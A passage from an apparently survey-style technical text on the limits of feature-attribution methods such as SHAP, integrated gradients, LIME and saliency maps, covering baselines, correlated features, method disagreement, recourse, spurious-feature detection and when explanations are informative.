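With more features, the scores can become even less informative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies all its features together, where the features are independent and each averages 0. The expected output is 0 unless every feature is known, so SHAP gives each feature the same score, f(x)/d, where d is the number of features. At the point (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores ⅓, though the slopes are 0.1, 1 and 10. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit additive models, in which each feature contributes separately, and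 that people can't rely on them in the same way for other models.

### Choices that change the scores

A different baseline can recover some of the lost information. If we compare our applicant with somebody who has a job but a bad payment record, the scores for job and record become 0 and 1 under AND, 0 and 0 under OR, and 0 and ½ under the average, so the three models now look different. But someone who sees only one set of scores can't tell what another baseline would have shown.

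On real models, the choice of baseline can even change whether a feature seems to raise or lower the output. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and with an average baseline gave most features opposite signs, for the same model and input. Because each baseline corresponds to a different question, Sarpong and Commey consider this disagreement a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline or when they present the result as the only correct attribution.

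Routine data preparation can unintentionally change the comparison between a case and its baseline. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with a few age ranges while keeping the same classifier. For KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores by sampling, this is exactly equivalent to rounding age in both the case and the baseline. The predicted class changed for no more than 5.8% of cases in any of the six conditions. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP scores changed a lot while the class stayed the same. LIME's score for age changed by more than its ordinary variation between runs in only two conditions. This is weak evidence in LIME's favor, since it was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP across repeated runs.

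Correlated features raise a harder problem. Suppose a model outputs a and ignores b, but b always equals a in the data. Our applicant has both, and hardly anyone else has either. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features from everyone in the data. It gives scores of 1 for a and 0 for b, because changing b alone never affects the output. Conditional (or observational) SHAP fills them in from people who share the applicant's known features. It gives each feature ½, because learning b reveals as much about the output as learning a.

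Whether conditional scores are the better choice depends on what the reader wants to know. An auditor may worry that a lender uses postcode as a stand-in for race, and conditional scores can reveal such a link even if race isn't an input to the model. But Kumar and colleagues report that others, including Merrick and Taly, find it paradoxical to give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

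Conditional SHAP requires someone to model how all the features relate to each other. Its scores also depend on which features the analyst lists separately, as Kumar and colleagues prove for a feature with an exact copy. Suppose we add a copy of the payment record to the lender's list of features and, as before, few people have either a steady job or a clean record. Under AND, the job's score rises from ½ to ⅔, and each copy of the record gets ⅙. Under OR, the job's score falls from ½ to ⅓, and each copy gets ⅓. Yet the models' outputs stay the same for every applicant in the data. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the two copies were a sensitive feature such as race, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results.

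Interventional SHAP needs no such modelling, but its scores depend partly on unrealistic combinations of features that were absent from the training data. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanations make the models look fair.

Users may not know whether their Shapley values are interventional or conditional. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP is defined conditionally but samples features as if they were independent, so in effect it computes interventional scores. When two features are perfectly correlated, the two versions can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider "the Shapley value of feature i" underdetermined until the researcher specifies the value function. For tree models on tabular data, they recommend reporting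 the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional version where the correlation is meaningful.

### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Averaging can give a score of zero to the feature that determines a prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features. The output is 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −½ if x₂ = 0. For the case (1, 1), x₂ is irrelevant in the sense that changing it alone leaves the output at 1. But if all four inputs are equally likely, x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets ¼.

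The average output is ¾. If we learn x₁ first, the expected output rises by ¼, to 1. If we learn x₂ first, it rises by ½, to 5/4, and learning x₁ then lowers it by ¼, to 1. The two contributions of x₁ cancel, and those of x₂, ½ and 0, average to ¼. The features are independent, so correlation does not explain the cancellation.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, give a similar example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model, a small decision tree, predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for other arts students, and none for those who don't study arts. Consider an honours student from an urban home who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees that the model predicts one activity, but it gets a SHAP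 score of 0, while her urban home gets 0.08 and her field of study gets −0.5.

If we change the predictions for the arts students from seven and four to three and two, the honours student's scores become 0.28 for honours status, 0.03 for her home and −0.22 for her field, so honours status now ranks first. The model treats honours students as it did before. Her scores changed because SHAP compares her with an average that includes students quite unlike her.

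Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such cases aren't isolated. Logic-based explanations consist of minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this misranking occurs for yes/no functions with an arbitrary number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues extended the argument to continuous functions, so it doesn't depend on the jumps in a decision tree.

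These results prove that the problem exists, but they provide much less evidence about how often a lender or a hospital would meet it. Marques-Silva and Huang chose the outputs of their tree by solving an equation that sets the honours score to zero. They also checked every yes/no function of four variables and found none that, like the college example, gives every relevant feature a score of zero and every irrelevant feature a nonzero score. Milder misrankings don't require such carefully chosen outputs, though. If the outputs change slightly, the honours score moves away from zero but can easily stay below the others.

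Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges the criticism but points to the method's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, which is fair, particularly since many published papers misread their SHAP scores. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes a more practical case. It accepts that nobody knows what a perfect attribution method looks like, but argues that this should guide research and that people shouldn't give up imperfect methods in the meantime.

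A better defence follows from Sarpong and Commey's account, although they don't discuss these examples. They argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they weren't designed for. In the two-feature example, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from ¾ to 5/4, and a score that averages such changes should reflect that. On this view the score of ¼ is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a measure of what keeps the prediction from changing. This defence justifies the calculation but gives up the usual reason for showing the score to people, who mostly want to know which features mattered to the decision.

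The critics blame the value function, not Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes one that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, as it should. Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the two kinds of score on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small data set about irises, but 0.21 or less on five of the other tabular sets and about zero on images of handwritten digits.

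The new value function corrects which features get credit, but averaging still hides how they work together. For our loan applicant, both features together guarantee the output under AND, and either alone guarantees it under OR, but averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ½ under both models.

### How far methods disagree

Practitioners often run into these differences without knowing their cause. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They worried when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order or with what sign, but they didn't expect the numbers to match.

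Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network that classified defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so one method tended to rank highly what the other ranked low. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

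Some of this disagreement follows a pattern. On the data about defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with integrated gradients. This makes sense because the first two measure slopes near the case, while integrated gradients compares the case with a baseline. The methods also disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a simpler logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest this may be because each method approximates a complex model badly in its own way. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same value function, baseline and other settings. The plain gradient and SHAP can't meet that condition.

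People seem to have little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting pairs to researchers and data scientists, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or came from people who didn't know how to decide. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement isn't evidence that the explanations contain what people need. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about the AND, OR and average models, yet both give all three models the same attributions.

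There is also a mathematical reason why no choice of method can settle the matter for good. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods each fit a linear function to the model over some neighbourhood of the case. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. For example, the plain gradient uses a tiny region around the case, while KernelSHAP uses versions of the case with some features removed.

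Han and colleagues define the distance from a model f to the class G of simple functions as the worst error of the best simple function:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the error of g at x)

They prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). By the definition of d(f, G), every function in G has an error at least that large at some input, so the proof picks such an input and draws a neighbourhood around it.

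With error measured as the absolute difference, the AND model's distance to the linear functions is ¼. The best linear function, ½a + ½b − ¼, is off by ¼ at all four inputs. The SHAP scores give the function ½a + ½b, which is exact for our applicant and the baseline but off by ½ for a person with only one feature. The gradient gives a + b − 1, which is exact for everyone with at least one feature but off by 1 for a person with neither. The gradient is therefore better for finding what happens if the applicant loses one feature, while SHAP is better for comparing the applicant with the baseline.

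The theorem doesn't show that any of a lender's applicants will fall in the bad neighbourhood. It also has no consequence when the model is linear, because the distance is then zero. A user who can say which inputs they care about can choose a method suited to those inputs, and Han and colleagues consider it futile to search for a best explanation without that information.

### Averaging the scores again

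Developers often want to know which features matter to a model as a whole, and they usually average again to find out. The SHAP software averages the absolute value of each feature's score over all cases and ranks the features by the result. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten experienced developers, all of whom used rankings of this kind.

Okeson and colleagues ranked the same scores in other ways to see what the average hides. One of their models used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average score but second by the range between its highest and lowest scores, because a few people had unusually large losses that strongly affected the model's predictions for them. Such extremes might reflect real circumstances or an error in the data, and a developer who saw only the usual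 ranking by average score would have little reason to check.

An average score doesn't separate how often a feature matters from how much it matters when it does. Capital gain ranked third by average score (0.73) but was among the three highest-scoring features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours made the top three for 34%, despite a much lower average score (0.43).

Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers the usual ranking, then added three alternatives. Several developers used the differences between rankings to find outliers or decide what to investigate next. They also became less sure that they understood the model, and one said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". This loss of confidence was probably an improvement, since the usual ranking had made them focus on a handful of features. But all seven saw the rankings in the same order, so some of their doubts may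 have come from being asked the same questions again. Their main complaint was that comparing several rankings would take too long in everyday work.

### Putting the interactions back

For two features, a single extra number restores what SHAP loses:

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

This interaction score measures how much more the two features contribute jointly than the sum of what each contributes alone. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Readers can use it to recover each value lost in SHAP's averaging. For example, if our applicant keeps the job but loses the clean payment record, the output is v(a) = v(∅) + φₐ − ½ · I(a, b), which gives 0 for AND, 1 for OR and ½ for the average.

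With more features, the list quickly gets too long to read. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A list with one number for every subset would restore the value function completely, but it would have more than a million entries, as many as the value function itself. Even then, the reader would know only how the model responds to mixtures of the applicant's values and the baseline's. Those mixtures cover every possible input if all the features are yes/no, with every one off in the baseline and on for the applicant, but for a feature such as income they leave out every value between the applicant's and the baseline's.

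Stopping at pairs keeps the list shorter, but it still takes more computation. Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients to pairs of features. Sarpong and Commey estimate that if integrated gradients needs K runs of a neural network, Integrated Hessians needs on the order of K², so 50 runs become about 2,500. Pairs also aren't always enough. In Kumar and colleagues' product model with three features, the expected output is still 0 when any two are known, so every pairwise score is 0 and the entire prediction comes from an interaction among all three.

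Large models that process text make both problems worse. Sarpong and Commey consider interactions the main difficulty in explaining such models word by word, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. "Not bad" is mild praise, but neither word is praise by itself. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words, before counting longer phrases. A readable explanation can list only a few strong interactions, so it is adequate only if the model depends on few others. To test this, a user can delete words from the text and check whether the listed scores predict the model's new outputs. If they don't, the explanation may have missed one large interaction or thousands of small ones.

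## Does a feature's score say what happens if the feature changes?

Even a complete list of interactions covers only mixtures of the applicant's values and the baseline's. An applicant usually wants to know about some other value, such as a slightly higher income. Many people infer the answer from the scores, as four of the nine interviewees did when they used SHAP to predict the effect of a higher value. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can fail to improve on random guessing for such questions.

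### The reader's question as a test

The proof treats the reader as someone running a statistical test. Suppose an applicant asks whether raising their income by up to some amount δ would raise the model's output. There are two possibilities for f:

H₀: the output does not rise

H₁: the output rises

The reader doesn't know f. They have the scores and some rule that turns the scores into "yes" or "no". The rule can be as simple as answering "yes" when income has a positive score. It can also be a complicated program, and it can involve chance. Two probabilities measure how good it is:

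sensitivity = the lowest probability of "yes" for any f in H₁

specificity = the lowest probability of "no" for any f in H₀

Sensitivity and specificity are each taken as the lowest value across models, because the reader needs a rule that works for whichever model the lender has. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. Every other way of guessing without the scores gives the same sum.

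The theorem states that if an attribution method is complete and linear, then for every rule

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Linearity means that the method explains a sum of functions term by term. In a model that adds up one curve per feature, each feature's score then depends only on its own curve. (If the features are correlated, this holds for interventional SHAP but not for the conditional version.)

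The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave the same way near the case but differently far from it. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and ordinary neural networks can compute them. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. If the baseline in a one-feature model were a single income just below the applicant's, the score for income would be the effect of that small change.

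### Why the score can't settle it

The idea of the proof fits into one dimension. Take a model with a single feature, let the inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, and explain the prediction for a person at x = 0. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score:

φ = f(0) − E[f(X)]

The functions x, −x and 0 each output 0 for this person and average 0 over all inputs, so the score is 0 for all three. Raising the feature raises the output of x, lowers the output of −x and leaves the output of 0 unchanged. Any rule based only on the score must give the answer "yes" with the same probability q for all three functions. "Yes" is correct for x, so the sensitivity is at most q, and "no" is correct for −x, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

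The same argument applies to scores other than zero. Let b(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.1). This function is zero within 0.1 of the person and rises on either side, and its average is 0.405. Adding a multiple of b to a function changes its average, and therefore the score, but leaves the function unchanged within 0.1 of the person.

| Function | Effect of a slight increase at x = 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
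| x | Output rises | 0 |
| −x | Output falls | 0 |
| 0 | No effect | 0 |
| x + 2b(x) | Output rises | −0.81 |
| −x − 2b(x) | Output falls | 0.81 |

We can give a rising, falling or flat function any score we like by choosing the multiple. A neural network with four hidden units of the most common type can compute any of these functions exactly. If the model has more features, we can change only the curve of the feature in question, so two models can respond in opposite ways to a change in that feature and still have identical lists of scores.

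For a lender, the bend would be a difference in how the model treats people with much higher or much lower incomes. That treatment affects the average output and therefore an applicant's score, but it doesn't affect what a small raise would do for the applicant.

Changing the population can have the same effect while the model stays fixed. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the function x₁ − x₂² and a person at (16, 4). The slope for x₂ is −8, so a small increase lowers the output. If x₂ is independent of x₁, its SHAP score is −3 when the population's x₂ values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, and +12 when they are spread evenly from 2 to 8. Someone who read the sign as advice on how to raise the output would decrease x₂ in the first population and increase it in the second.

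### Trained models and objections

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of functions, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads readers about any particular model. A reader may also know enough to rule out the functions that cause the problem. If the lender guarantees that the output never falls as income rises, the reader knows the direction of income's effect without needing the scores.

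Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks. They tested attributions for recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different decision, and for finding spurious features, which a model uses although it shouldn't. SHAP and integrated gradients often did about as well as random guessing, so the problem also occurs in ordinary models, not only in functions built for a proof.

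The functions can also be very simple. In the family

f(x) = axⁿ − x

with an odd n above 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the sign of the score points the wrong way for exactly half of all people. The slopes at x and −x are equal, but the scores have opposite signs, so one of the two must be wrong.

Part of this failure comes from reading the score naively. Even in a linear model, anyone below a feature's average gets a SHAP score with the opposite sign to the slope. The recourse experiments judged methods by the raw sign, which is how many users read the score, but an expert would first divide the score by the signed difference between the person's value and the feature's average. In the example with x₁ − x₂², this division gives the correct sign for the person at 4 in both populations.

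The correction helps somewhat, so the experiments may underestimate what a careful expert could get from the scores. But the corrected score can still have the wrong sign. For x³ − x with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, dividing the score by x gives x² − 1, which is never positive. The true slope is positive whenever |x| is greater than about 0.58, so the corrected sign is wrong for 42% of inputs. The theorem also applies to the expert, since it covers every rule.

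Sarpong and Commey offer a more favourable reading, that interventional SHAP shows how the prediction would change if someone forced the feature to its baseline value. This is exactly right when there is one feature and a single baseline input, but it fails once features interact. Under the AND model of the previous section, losing the job lowered the output by 1, but the job's score was ½. Even where the reading holds, it covers only a change to the baseline value, while the applicant may be thinking of a smaller change or one in the opposite direction.

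Another defence is that attribution has a different purpose. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes it from estimating the average effect of changing a feature. On this account, an attribution explains why one input's prediction deviates from the baseline, and when two features produce an effect jointly, the method should divide that effect between them. This goal is coherent, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. But anyone who defends attribution this way has to accept that users can't rely on the scores to decide which features to change.

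The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. If the slope at the case is positive, a small enough increase in the feature will raise the output, but the gradient alone doesn't show how small the increase must be. For the function h in the first section, the slope for income was 2 at the applicant's position, yet increasing income by one unit lowered the output by 2. An increase of t units changes the output by 2t(1 − t − t²), so any increase below about 0.62 units raises the output and any larger one lowers it.

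### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the output, so they don't need to infer the effect from the feature's score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this once a user has stated exactly what they want to know, and calculate how many queries to the model it takes.

Suppose the applicant can move a feature within a range of width d and wants to know whether the output passes some threshold anywhere in that range. Assume that moving the feature by one unit never changes the output by more than L. If the output exceeds the threshold by at least e at some point, it must stay above the threshold for a distance of e/L on both sides. A query at a random point in the range lands in this stretch with probability 2e/(Ld), so n queries have a sensitivity of

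1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))ⁿ

The specificity is perfect, because a query that passes the threshold is itself proof that the output can pass it.

With L = 1, d = 0.05 and e = 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of about 92% if the peak isn't at the edge of the range. At the edge, half of the stretch falls outside the range, and five queries guarantee a sensitivity of only 67%. Evenly spaced queries would do better than random ones. Each query covers 0.01 on each side, so three are certain to find the peak wherever it is.

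The number of queries needed depends heavily on L, which is rarely known for a real network. If L were 10 instead of 1, five random queries would have a sensitivity of 18%, and reaching 92% again would take more than 60. Decision trees have no finite L because their output jumps, but a developer can list the values at which they split on a feature and query once between each neighbouring pair, which gives the complete curve for that applicant.

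Testing several features at once takes many more queries. If ten features can all move together, a random query has to land in the right stretch for each of them, which has probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. About 20,000 queries then give a sensitivity of 88%. Testing the ten features separately would take only 50 queries but would miss every improvement that requires changing two features together.

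For one feature, these queries are points on an ICE curve. Their advantage over SHAP is that they run the model on the values the applicant asked about. SHAP software also runs the model many times, but it averages over other people's values. The applicant usually can't run the model, so the lender has to do it for them. The answer also describes only how the model responds. In reality, a person who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their working hours, tax and debts.

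### Advice that works and advice that is stable

Bilodeau and colleagues show that some methods can fail to give useful advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that even a method designed to give useful advice cannot also be robust.

An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get a good enough result by changing their features by at most a distance δ, the list of scores points in a direction that leads to such a result. The size of the scores doesn't matter. An attribution is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny difference between two people never produces a jump in their explanations. Both properties seem reasonable to ask for, since similar people should presumably get similar advice.

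Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for any nontrivial way of measuring what people want from the decision, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move by at most 1. Moving right works for everyone at −0.25 or above, and moving left works for everyone at 0.25 or below. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous score has to pass through zero somewhere between those points. Moving in either direction would work there, but a score of zero indicates neither.

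Existing methods fail because they give no advice or can give misleading advice. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so the person at 0 gets no advice. For e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients score is negative everywhere except at 0. If people want to lower the output and can move by at most 1, someone at x = 2 must move right, but the negative score points left, where the output is higher.

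Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they cannot also be continuous. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside, the nearest way out for a rejected person is directly away from the centre. Two people on opposite sides of the centre therefore get opposite advice, however close together they are.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested explanation methods on a model that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME correctly showed that a darker background would help. For another, none of the methods showed a change that would help. The gradient methods scored every pixel at zero, a second version of LIME gave all pixels the same large positive score, and SHAP gave them all a barely visible negative one. Following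 the positive or negative scores wouldn't help, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

This result is milder than the theorem about SHAP because it rules out only a combination of properties. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first. That seems right, because an applicant is better off with advice that works than with advice that resembles the neighbours' advice. They also prove there is no conflict when the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input, which shifts smoothly as the person's features change. Linear models meet this condition, but most complex models don't.

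A more practical solution is to allow more than one explanation. A lender could list every direction that would lead to approval. Near the centre of the circle, the list would be long and almost the same for everyone, so a small difference between two applicants would no longer produce opposite advice.

### Finding features a model shouldn't use

Developers often use attributions to check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Here too, they want to know whether the output would change without the watermark. For images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its score.

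Neither a zero score nor a large one is enough to tell what happens if the feature changes. For the function f(x) = x, the score of x was 0 at the average input, although the output depends only on x. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function. A large score can also mislead an auditor. Suppose x₁ is a useful signal plus noise, and x₂ measures only the noise. A good model computes x₁ − x₂, so it uses x₂ even though x₂ has no statistical link to the outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give such variables nonzero scores. The scores correctly reflect the model's use of x₂, but someone looking for signs of a disease, or for a shortcut, could easily misread them.

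Some saliency maps may hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't help debug what the network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. So failing the original test isn't conclusive, and passing it shows little more than that the map depends on the network's weights.

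A harder test is to plant a spurious feature and see whether the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag into hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They did the same with knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and also tried stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into the associated class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

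When the tag was in the image, the maps of spurious networks highlighted it, but the maps of normal networks often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images get 1. For integrated gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one. For the plain gradient on dog images, it was 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so the map of the network that ignored the tag was slightly closer to the ideal. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

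A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may have only images without one. On such images, the maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb these values indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective.

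Even if the maps contain the information, a developer would have trouble using it. Developers normally have one network and no clean copy to compare it with, and maps differ between networks for harmless reasons. *Signal or noise?* trained networks to classify electrocardiograms and found an average correlation of 0.52 between maps from networks that differed only in their random seed. The maps also didn't show what mattered within a highlighted region. A bright T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat, could mean the network responded to its height, its shape or its timing, so a doctor couldn't tell which change would alter the prediction.

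*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that some of this instability is unavoidable. When features are correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them, and order every feature. Averaging scores across many models makes the ranking more stable but leaves correlated features tied.

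Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who saw saliency maps. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model, even when the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names in advance, got a median of 2, and only with the warning.

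Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested 16 saliency methods on a task that should have been easy. They trained a network to misclassify images that contained a small planted picture. A smiley face, for instance, made it classify images as "bullfrog" 96% of the time. They then checked whether each method's maps highlighted the planted pictures. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using any information about the network.

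Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, was the only one of the 16 methods that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, Shapley value sampling and a few others were modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion is the most direct way to test what happens when a feature is removed, so its success is consistent with the case for direct querying. However, the planted pictures were square patches, which may have suited a method that covers patches. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations.

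Occlusion also can't cover a feature that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training images. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, highlighted the sheep, although the cause of the mistake was the missing patch. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction to the most influential training images and the regions that mattered within them.

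Recent work tends to use explanations to find possible shortcuts and then tests them by changing the input. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts across a whole data set. It compares the image regions that matter to a model with those that matter to a second model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. If both models rank the regions similarly, the first may be using the attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) goes further by masking the suspicious regions to see whether the model's performance changes. Both methods require the auditor to know which attribute to check.

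*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar procedure to text but starts from the model's mistakes instead of its attributions. If a classifier has learned to associate a surface cue with the positive label, it should mislabel negative texts as positive more often when they contain the cue. The program keeps only the cues that pass a statistical test for this difference. It then generates altered versions of the texts and runs the classifier on them to check whether the cue itself changes the prediction.

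## When does an explanation tell us anything about a complex function?

A developer who removes a cue from a text and reruns the classifier learns something definite about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised and retitled in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask whether someone who has only an explanation learns anything definite. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerned one question, the effect of changing a feature, whereas Günther and colleagues cover every question a reader could settle by seeing the model's outputs for a finite number of other random people.

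They start with what the reader knows beforehand. The function class F contains every function that the model might be. If the reader knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, F is the set of all decision trees. The prediction for the applicant x₀ then rules out every function with a different output there, which leaves

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

The explanation rules out the functions that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves

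F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀

An explanation can rule out some functions without revealing anything useful, so the definition is based on predictions for other people. For a random sample x₁, …, xₙ from the population, each function in F_predict gives a combination of outputs. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which some function in F_predict gives a combination that no function in F_explain gives. It is uninformative if, for practically every sample, each function in F_predict has a counterpart in F_explain with the same outputs on that sample.

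The first version of the paper used Rademacher complexity instead, a standard measure of how well a class of functions G can fit random labels:

Rₙ(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Each person in the sample gets a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the formula uses the function in G whose outputs agree best with the labels. Suppose outputs range from −1 to 1 and the sample has two people. The class of all functions can always match both labels, so its complexity is 1. A constant function can match both labels only when they are equal, which happens half the time, so the class of constant functions has a complexity of ½. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because random labels agree with it as often as they disagree. Under the old definition, an explanation was informative if F_explain had a lower complexity than F_predict.

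The revised paper keeps this as a stricter alternative. An explanation that lowers the complexity is always informative under the new definition, but an informative explanation need not lower it. Suppose a model could have produced any output from −1 to 1, and an explanation reveals that it only outputs −1 or 1. The reader can rule out an output of 0.3 for anyone, but the remaining functions may fit random labels as well as before. The old definition also didn't work for functions with unlimited outputs, because both complexities can be infinite.

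### Simple cases

The simplest uninformative explanation just repeats the prediction. It is perfectly faithful, but it leaves F_predict unchanged. Researchers therefore can't show that an explanation is useful by testing only its faithfulness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to give any insight. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. (When the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, they agreed with 22.)

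At the other extreme, the gradient of a linear function f is as informative as an explanation can be, because f is the only function left in F_explain.

Tiny wiggles are enough to destroy this. Take the linear credit model from the first section and add a ripple:

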